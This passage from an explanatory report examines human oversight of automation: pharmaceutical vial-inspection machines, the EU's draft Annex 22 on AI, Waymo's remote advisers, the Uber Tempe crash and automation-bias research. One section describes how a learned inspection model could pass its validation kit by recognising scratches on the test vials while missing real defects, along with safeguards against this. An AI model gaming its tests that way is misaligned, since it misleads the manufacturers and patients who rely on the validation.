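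A manufacturer can also set a fixed detection rate for the machine to meet. ECA Academy's *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* considers it reasonable to apply criteria similar to those human inspectors must meet. The manufacturer then doesn't have to repeat the human half of the experiment for each machine, but the fixed rate is only as reliable as the earlier measurements of human inspectors it is based on.

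### What people do after the handover

Inspectors used to decide whether to accept or reject each vial. Once a machine takes over, staff check the machine instead, starting with a kit of known defects. Posset and colleagues advise running the kit before and after every batch, and Annex 1 also calls for such tests at regular intervals during the batch. This is a routine version of planting known errors among a planner's proposals. However, the kit may contain only fairly obvious defects, such as large particles and empty containers, in which case it would reveal a broken camera but might not reveal a small loss of sensitivity to fibres.

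Many machines also have a "grey channel" for containers they cannot classify. If bubbles were the reason, staff can let the containers rest until most of the bubbles have gone, then inspect them again. This lets the manufacturer keep the machine on a strict setting while discarding fewer good vials. But an inspector who detects a particle 70% of the time will pass three in ten of the defective vials in the grey channel, so the manufacturer has to show during validation that the arrangement works.

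Staff should not re-inspect containers that the machine has firmly rejected. ECA Academy's *Automated Visual Inspection* warns that an employee may pass a defective container, and that US regulators could regard the practice as "testing into compliance". If the machine correctly rejected 100 vials and an inspector with a 70% detection rate checked them again, about 30 would go back into the batch. A wasted good vial usually does far less harm than a defective one that reaches a patient, so people may add to the machine's rejections but not cancel them. Amazon's managers faced no such asymmetry, because ordering too much and ordering too little can both be expensive.

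Staff also track the reject rate from batch to batch and investigate when it exceeds a limit, which Shabushnig says is usually the average plus three standard deviations. An upper limit can help them spot a bad batch, but not a machine that has begun to miss defects, because its reject rate would fall.

After the machine has finished, people inspect a random sample of the vials it accepted. The sample usually passes only if it has no critical defects, such as a crack that could let in bacteria, and at most a few lesser ones. If it fails, the manufacturer inspects the whole batch again and takes a second sample, often with stricter limits. Posset and colleagues point out that a machine that missed a defect once will probably miss it again, so somebody has to decide whether people should do the second inspection instead.

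Inspectors can learn little about rare defects from one sample. Suppose one accepted vial in 1,000 contains a particle that inspectors detect 70% of the time. If they examine 300 vials from a batch, they have about a 19% chance of finding at least one such particle. Over 20 such batches, the chance rises above 98%, which is why Posset and colleagues want manufacturers to track sample results over time. They also suggest that people occasionally re-inspect a large part of a batch, such as 5,000 units.

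Inspectors also stay in practice by examining samples and doubtful vials and by requalifying every year, so they could go back to inspecting whole batches if the machine failed.

### The Qualified Person

In the EU, a manufacturer cannot release a batch until a Qualified Person certifies it under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015). According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person must ensure that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice.

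She is therefore an approver, but she need not have inspected any vials herself. ECA Academy's *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that she can delegate tasks and rely on the company's quality systems, provided she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". For visual inspection, Posset and colleagues advise giving her the reject figures for the whole batch and the results of the manual sample in an easy-to-read form.

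The Qualified Person is better placed than an approver who sees only a program's summary, because the sample results come from people who looked at the vials themselves. She also makes one decision for a whole batch, so she has time to ask why the reject rate jumped or whether an investigation is still open. But she can't correct for poor inspection of the sample. If the inspectors are poor at seeing fibres, the results she relies on to certify the batch will undercount them.

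### What deep learning changes

Older inspection machines follow rules that engineers write, such as rules about the size and movement of a dark spot in a series of images. With deep learning, a neural network learns from labelled images to tell good containers from defective ones. The main attraction is that this could reduce false rejects. According to Posset and colleagues, camera systems still cannot tell particles from air bubbles, and a network that could do so would save a lot of medicine.

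Suppose a batch of 100,000 vials includes 100 defective ones, and a machine catches 90 of them while rejecting 2% of the good vials. It discards 1,998 good vials to remove 90 defective ones. If a new model halves the false-reject rate and catches the same defects, the manufacturer saves 999 good vials. The manufacturer could instead make the new model more sensitive, so that it catches more than 90 defects but rejects as many good vials as before. ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* notes that a higher probability of detection brings more false rejects. A supplier that reports an improvement in only one of the two rates may therefore have achieved it by making the other worse.

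Convincing evidence for deep learning would therefore include both rates and the inspectors' results for the same vials. Neither Posset and colleagues' 2025 guide nor the EU's draft rules on AI give such figures for a learned model, and the size of the gain is uncertain.

International Pharmaceutical Industry (2025) reports that inspection machines with AI fall under the same rules as traditional ones, so they must still be compared with manual inspection before they replace an inspector. Suppliers must lock the model before production, so it can't keep learning from the vials it inspects, and improvements have to wait for a new release.

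Learning from examples creates a new way for a machine to pass the test without reliably detecting defects. Posset and colleagues advise manufacturers to mark the defective vials in a kit invisibly, because inspectors might recognise a readable number. A network could pick up subtler clues, such as scratches that the kit's defective vials have collected over years of handling. If its developers trained it on those vials, it could score very well on the kit and then miss particles in new, unscratched vials.

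### The EU's draft Annex 22

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates, proposed rules for such models in July 2025. PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for these uses.

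A deterministic model can still reject a vial on some passes and accept it on others, because the particle inside moves and each pass produces different images. The Knapp test therefore remains necessary.

Under a clause headed "No decrease", a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The clause would extend the principle behind vial inspection to every critical use of AI in making medicines. A company that had never measured its staff's accuracy would have to do so before automating their work.

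An expert in the process must approve the acceptance criteria before testing begins. The test data must cover both common and rare cases, with enough examples in each subgroup, such as each type and severity of defect, for the results to be statistically reliable. If the expert has set a separate criterion for fibres, a model could fail that criterion despite performing well on average.

PIC/S also wants the test kept separate from the training, so developers should not have access to the test data, and the physical objects in the final test should generally not be ones already shown to the model. The manufacturer must record which features of an image led to each decision, for example with a heat map, and somebody must review them before approving the results. If the map highlighted the area around a scratch, the reviewer would know that the model had learned the wrong thing. LEO Pharma's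 staff made much the same check when they looked for bubbles. Where the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided", as a machine with a grey channel does.

### Checking the person who checks the AI

Some models only advise a person, who makes the decision. If a manufacturer has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person decides, PIC/S would require the manufacturer to define that person's responsibility in writing, keep records, and monitor her training and the consistency of her work, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, she may have to review every output.

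Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the manufacturer may test the model less if it shows that the human reviewer is a dependable check. He considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more experience testing software than testing reviewers.

One of Bhandari's clients had an AI tool that read reports of deviations, or departures from normal procedure, and proposed a risk rating for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile",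 it rated the event low or medium, and some of those events should have been rated high.

Monitoring the approvers' consistency would not have exposed the error, since they consistently approved the wrong ratings. Manufacturers already test vial inspectors for accuracy, and they could test the approvers the same way by planting reports that the tool is known to rate wrongly. The draft doesn't explicitly ask for this or set a minimum catch rate. Bhandari's client instead decided to require a formal assessment before using the tool at a new site.

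### Objections and present status

The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. Industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the use of generative AI in critical tasks under strong risk controls. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that a leading objection was to banning particular technologies outright, whatever the task and the safeguards. The objection has some merit, since a language model that drafts a report for an expert to check poses a different risk from one that releases medicine. But the tool at Bhandari's client also only made proposals for experts to check.

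Dropping the ban might change less than its critics hope. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the draft's testing requirements also conflict with how language models work. A manufacturer that doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't prove that the test data wasn't included. It also can't rely on the model's explanations, which are generated after the answer, or treat the model's probabilities as measures of factual accuracy. Vial inspection is largely unaffected by this dispute, because a locked image classifier can meet the draft's conditions as they stand.

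EMA arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the questions for experts included how much human oversight such systems would still need, and whether they should be barred from some critical decisions regardless of safeguards and oversight. In February the agency expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but on 25 November Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described it as a work in progress.

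## Driverless taxis: from safety driver to remote adviser

The safety driver of a self-driving test car sits behind the wheel, monitors the software as it drives, and takes over if it makes a dangerous mistake, which may not happen for weeks. This job is much harder to do well than inspecting vials, because vial inspectors always have something to examine. Even they should take frequent breaks, yet Uber, which was testing such cars in 2018, required its drivers to take a break only after four and a half hours. Driverless taxis now run without a safety driver, and some of their support staff work in distant offices, answering questions that the cars send.

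### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last six seconds before the collision, using the car's data and video from a camera facing the driver.

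| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Car continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Car continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | Car continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
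| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Driver turns the wheel |

The software never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

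Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. So when the software calculated that only very hard braking would prevent a collision, it waited one second to confirm the hazard or let the driver take over. The design relied on the driver most during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. Afterwards, the car could brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. By then it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently.

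She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

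Both findings are fair, but the second is more useful to anyone designing such a job. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Someone who has watched a machine succeed that often has learned that looking away usually does no harm. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

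Uber had also removed two protections. The car, a Volvo, came with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo system's radar could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

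The car also lacked a second employee, who could have spotted the pedestrian and would have discouraged the driver from watching television. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to a single driver, which allowed it to run more test cars.

Uber could still have used the video to check whether its drivers were paying attention, but supervisors rarely watched it, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, and she had recently received an award for her performance.

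When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second wait.

### Advising a car without driving it

Uber's changes gave the monitor more support, while Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nobody in that role. Its cars carry no safety driver, and its remote staff do not watch the cars either.

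In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The next day he questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, at a Senate hearing. The Blaze quotes Peña as saying that Waymo's remote workers "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". He agreed that they help the cars through difficult situations. Some people treated this as an embarrassing admission. Miller (2026) rejects that reaction in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* and would like people to talk about the partnership between humans and driverless cars as something normal.

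Remote driving differs from guidance because a remote driver steers and brakes over a network, so even a short delay can be dangerous. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Interiano writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that the driverless lorry company Aurora doesn't permit remote driving and that its staff can only give information or advice.

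In its reply to the senator, Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it reaches the shoulder. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote adviser a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. It may send one even when it could proceed confidently without help. While it waits, it stays in control and keeps using its sensors, and it usually resolves the question before the adviser replies.

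Waymo's system assigns the question to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Before answering, she sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. In harder cases, she can suggest a path for the car to follow or tell it to use a particular lane.

The car checks the advice against current conditions and decides whether to follow it, wait or reject it. In one Waymo video, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

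Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". It puts the median one-way transmission delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

This is recommendation mode in reverse, since the person advises and the machine decides. The remote adviser is closest to the approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme. As with the approver, the adviser's usefulness depends on whether the system detects that it needs help, which is also a problem for coding agents that stop to ask. If the car is confident but wrong, it sends no question, and no adviser has a reason to look.

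Without a safety driver, the car's software has to handle every sudden danger alone. Waymo accepts this, and says that remote agents are not there to help avoid collisions. Given what happened in Tempe, the change may well be worthwhile, because people are better at answering a specific question than at watching for hours in case something goes wrong.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in mid-February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about half are in the United States. A senior team, all based in the US, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

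Human Progress argues that this ratio disproves the idea that people are secretly driving the cars. It adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule. Under the original rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty.

The argument is sound, because if all the cars were in service, 70 people working without a pause could give each one an average of 84 seconds of attention an hour. But the ratio of people to cars doesn't show how often the cars request help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. Waymo said it was a trade secret, and that the raw number was not material because its cars resolve most requests themselves.

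The number of requests does affect staffing. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer it. Answering them all takes 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, which keeps 25 agents busy. A staff of 70 can answer 8,400 requests an hour. The table shows what happens as the cars send requests more often, assuming that the requests arrive evenly and agents answer them in order.

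| Questions per car per hour | Total questions per hour | People needed | Unanswered after one hour with 70 staff | Wait for a new question by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 9,000 | 75 | 600 | About 4 minutes |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 | 9,600 | About 69 minutes |

A staff of 70 seems more than enough at one question an hour, but at six they fall behind immediately and the backlog keeps growing. If the rate then drops back to one, they still need almost two hours to clear it.

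A surge in one city could overwhelm the staff. Suppose 1,000 of the cars each ask six questions an hour while the other 2,000 ask one. At 30 seconds an answer, the work would occupy 67 people, and the staff could barely cope. If the problem were unfamiliar and each answer took 45 seconds, the work would occupy 100 people. Since agents serve a shared pool of cars, those in unaffected cities might have to wait too.

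Waymo says that software improvements have greatly reduced requests per mile, and that it will adjust staffing to match. That makes sense for ordinary days but could leave the company less prepared for emergencies. If the normal rate fell to one request per car every two hours, 13 people could handle it, but an emergency in which every car sent six requests an hour would still require 150.

### The San Francisco power cut

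On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

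SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 "stoppages", which may involve fewer cars because one car can stop more than once. The queue also affected people outside Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for emergency services.

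Waymo's four centres offered little protection against this. If one centre fails, the others can take over its work, but during the power cut the centres had too many questions to answer. Waymo's account mentions only this backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had trouble reaching an agent.

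The usual fallback also made matters worse. Aurora says that a lorry that gets no answer can make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. This works for one vehicle on a road with space at the side, but when hundreds of taxis stop in a crowded city, they block one another. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. That order is hard to arrange if the system treats each car's request separately.

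Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It is giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Waymo introduced these requests out of caution in its early days and now says they need to suit a larger fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews.

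Dropping this question is probably right, because the cars already have a rule for dark signals. But if a car mistook a working light for a dark one, there would be one fewer check to catch the error. The change also prepares Waymo mainly for another power cut, and an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's supervisors doubted that the promised changes would be enough.

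Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and if necessary it calls in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the most useful of these measures in an emergency, but the company has to do it early, because once a queue has formed, the cars in it are already stopped in the road.

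### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, Texas, an agent did answer, but incorrectly. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

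Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The car acted correctly until a human adviser answered its question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that the passing traffic prompted the question, although NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, bad human driving led the car to ask for advice on a decision it had already made correctly, and the adviser's answer reversed that decision.

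Markey's office argues, largely correctly, that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But if it requests help because its software can't reliably interpret the bus's signals, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard therefore protects better against advice that would cause an immediate collision than against a factual mistake.

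Waymo could reduce the risk by copying the rule for rejected vials, which lets people reject more vials but not reverse a rejection. One agent could keep a car waiting behind a possible school bus, but two agents would have to agree independently before the car could move. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily, and the second answer would add to the agents' workload, so Waymo could limit the rule to the few questions where a wrong answer might kill someone.

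Waymo tests agents on each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. It measures their accuracy and speed, which can conflict, particularly when there is a queue. It does not publish an error rate. If each car sent one question an hour, for example, agents would receive 72,000 questions a day and, at 99.9% accuracy, would answer 72 of them incorrectly.

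Remote staff are only part of the school-bus problem, however. Texas officials had already reported that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The published accounts do not say whether an agent was involved in those earlier cases. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not completely fix the problem. Another car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

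### The crash record and the rules for remote staff

These failures are only part of the cars' safety record. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but even a much smaller reduction would be valuable in the United States, which has about 40,000 road deaths a year.

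The figure describes the whole hybrid system, including the remote agents, and does not show how much the agents contribute. It also excludes incidents such as blocking an ambulance or making an illegal pass without hurting anyone. Less serious collisions still happen. The NTSB is investigating one in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a pedestrian, a student who reported minor injuries.

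The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, with more to follow, and that its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. The staffing figures from February may therefore be out of date.

When Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings in March 2026, no federal standards governed remote assistance, though some narrower rules applied. Zoox cites a California regulation on training remote staff and says its federal exemption for demonstrating its vehicles comes with training and reporting requirements. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on a bill to impose "strict guardrails", according to a statement from his office.

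Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Senator Markey's particular concern about workers overseas. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses them, and its staff in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences. The company says it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate and leaves the most complex emergencies to its US team. Markey's office also objects to the longer transmission delay, but an extra tenth of a second each way matters little when an agent takes several seconds to answer. His office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

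Markey's demand that companies disclose how often their cars request help is more relevant than a ban on overseas staff. A ban would not have prevented the error in Austin, which was made in Michigan, or added capacity during the power cut. Regulators could also require companies to report how long cars wait for help at the busiest times and how often agents are wrong, and to show that they can take cars off the road before the queue grows too long.

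## Whether supervisors can still supervise: the legal duty and the experiments

No US federal standard specifies what a robotaxi's remote adviser must be able to do. The EU has a general rule on human supervision of AI, Article 14 of its AI Act. It requires suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

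The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do. She must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. In any particular case, she must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. She also needs a stop button, or something similar, to halt the system safely. Suppliers must enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

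These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from the standards body Danish Standards, says the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before the rules apply. Those standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into working procedures, so companies do not yet know exactly what they must do to meet the "effectively" requirement.

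Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who study the legal effect of naming automation bias, describe the supplier's duty as enabling awareness of it. That duty is modest, because an approver can know that people rely too much on machines and still not know which of the day's 200 proposals is wrong.

A stop button is also of little use to someone who doesn't realise she needs it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode for climbing away from the runway, while the pilots kept trying to land. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them overpower it by pushing against the controls. They could have disconnected it, but they never worked out that it was causing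 the trouble. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation of why such failures happen comes from Bainbridge (1983), whose *Ironies of Automation* argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, and has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

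Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target and correcting. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Because she takes over when something has already gone wrong, she also needs more skill than usual.

She also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has to act immediately must decide with very little information. Her general understanding of the process is also likely to be weaker, because people develop it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators,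 whose successors would never have run the process by hand.

Close monitoring can't make up for this. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour something that hardly changes, which helps explain the Tempe safety driver's position. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

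Bainbridge's last argument concerns a computer installed because it makes decisions better than a person. It considers too many factors too quickly for the operator to check its work as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, there is little reason to expect it to be good enough to assess the computer's. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

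This goes too far as a general claim, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A Hong Kong planner who could never fit 2,600 jobs into a week can still see that two of them should not share a stretch of track. A person may also know something the computer doesn't, as the car parts buyers did when their suppliers told them which new parts were failing. The argument is much stronger when the supervisor has only the information the computer has and less time to consider it.

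Later writers have mostly supported Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Reviews of cases cannot show how large the effects are, so researchers have turned to experiments to measure them.

### Performance after the automation fails

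If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it breaks down. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested this by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it automated the same function to a higher level or also took over a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

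Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. The correlation runs from +1, where more automation always goes with a higher result, to −1, where it always goes with a lower one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
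|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern fits Bainbridge's argument, although the last two results are at the edge of statistical significance. The correlations show only how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much, so a company can't subtract 0.34 from 0.51 and conclude that automation is worth having.

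The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action, where the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. A trade-off that steep would matter a lot to a bus depot choosing between a program that estimates brake wear and one that writes the schedule. But the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after failure, so the figure is weak support for a general rule.

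Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the numbers to a refinery. Short experiments can show that people lose track of what a machine is doing, but they reveal little about skills that take years to fade.

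### Consenting to more than the pilot asked for

In the takeover experiments, the automation broke down completely, whereas an approver has to catch a wrong proposal from a machine that seems to be working normally.

Olson and Sarter tested 30 airline pilots, who often consented to such proposals. In a companion paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), they separate the errors into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction is unsuitable or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current altitude. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

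Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. In Olson's example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway, because the restrictions may no longer apply. Pilots tend to check the instruments that should confirm what they asked for. The display correctly shows the new runway, and nothing prompts them to look for the missing restrictions.

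A planner who asks a scheduling program to add one urgent job could make the same mistake. She would check that the job was there and approve the schedule, without noticing that the program had cancelled an inspection to make room.

Automation bias explains only part of this. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The second finding fits poorly with a law under which overseers should remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on machines. Suspicion may not help a person who doesn't know what the machine is about to do. Olson and Sarter attributed the difficulties to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' trouble predicting its behaviour, and a warning about bias improves neither.

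### The skills that airline pilots kept and lost

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both in 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from basic instruments, but only two still practised it with all the automation off.

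The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble with the mental work that the flight computer normally does for them. When they had to navigate without it, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures.

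| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Article 14 treats noticing an anomaly and addressing it as parts of one ability, but many pilots in this simulator did the first without managing the second in time. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether to stop the AI had also noticed something odd but could not judge it.

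Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works. That is plausible, but with 16 volunteers it is hard to rule out that some pilots were less attentive regardless of automation. The researchers also hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so the study shows which skills were weak but doesn't prove that automation weakened them.

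The result is still discouraging for planners and approvers. Their work is almost entirely keeping track of a situation, deciding what comes next and recognising when something doesn't fit, and the pilots were worst at this kind of task.
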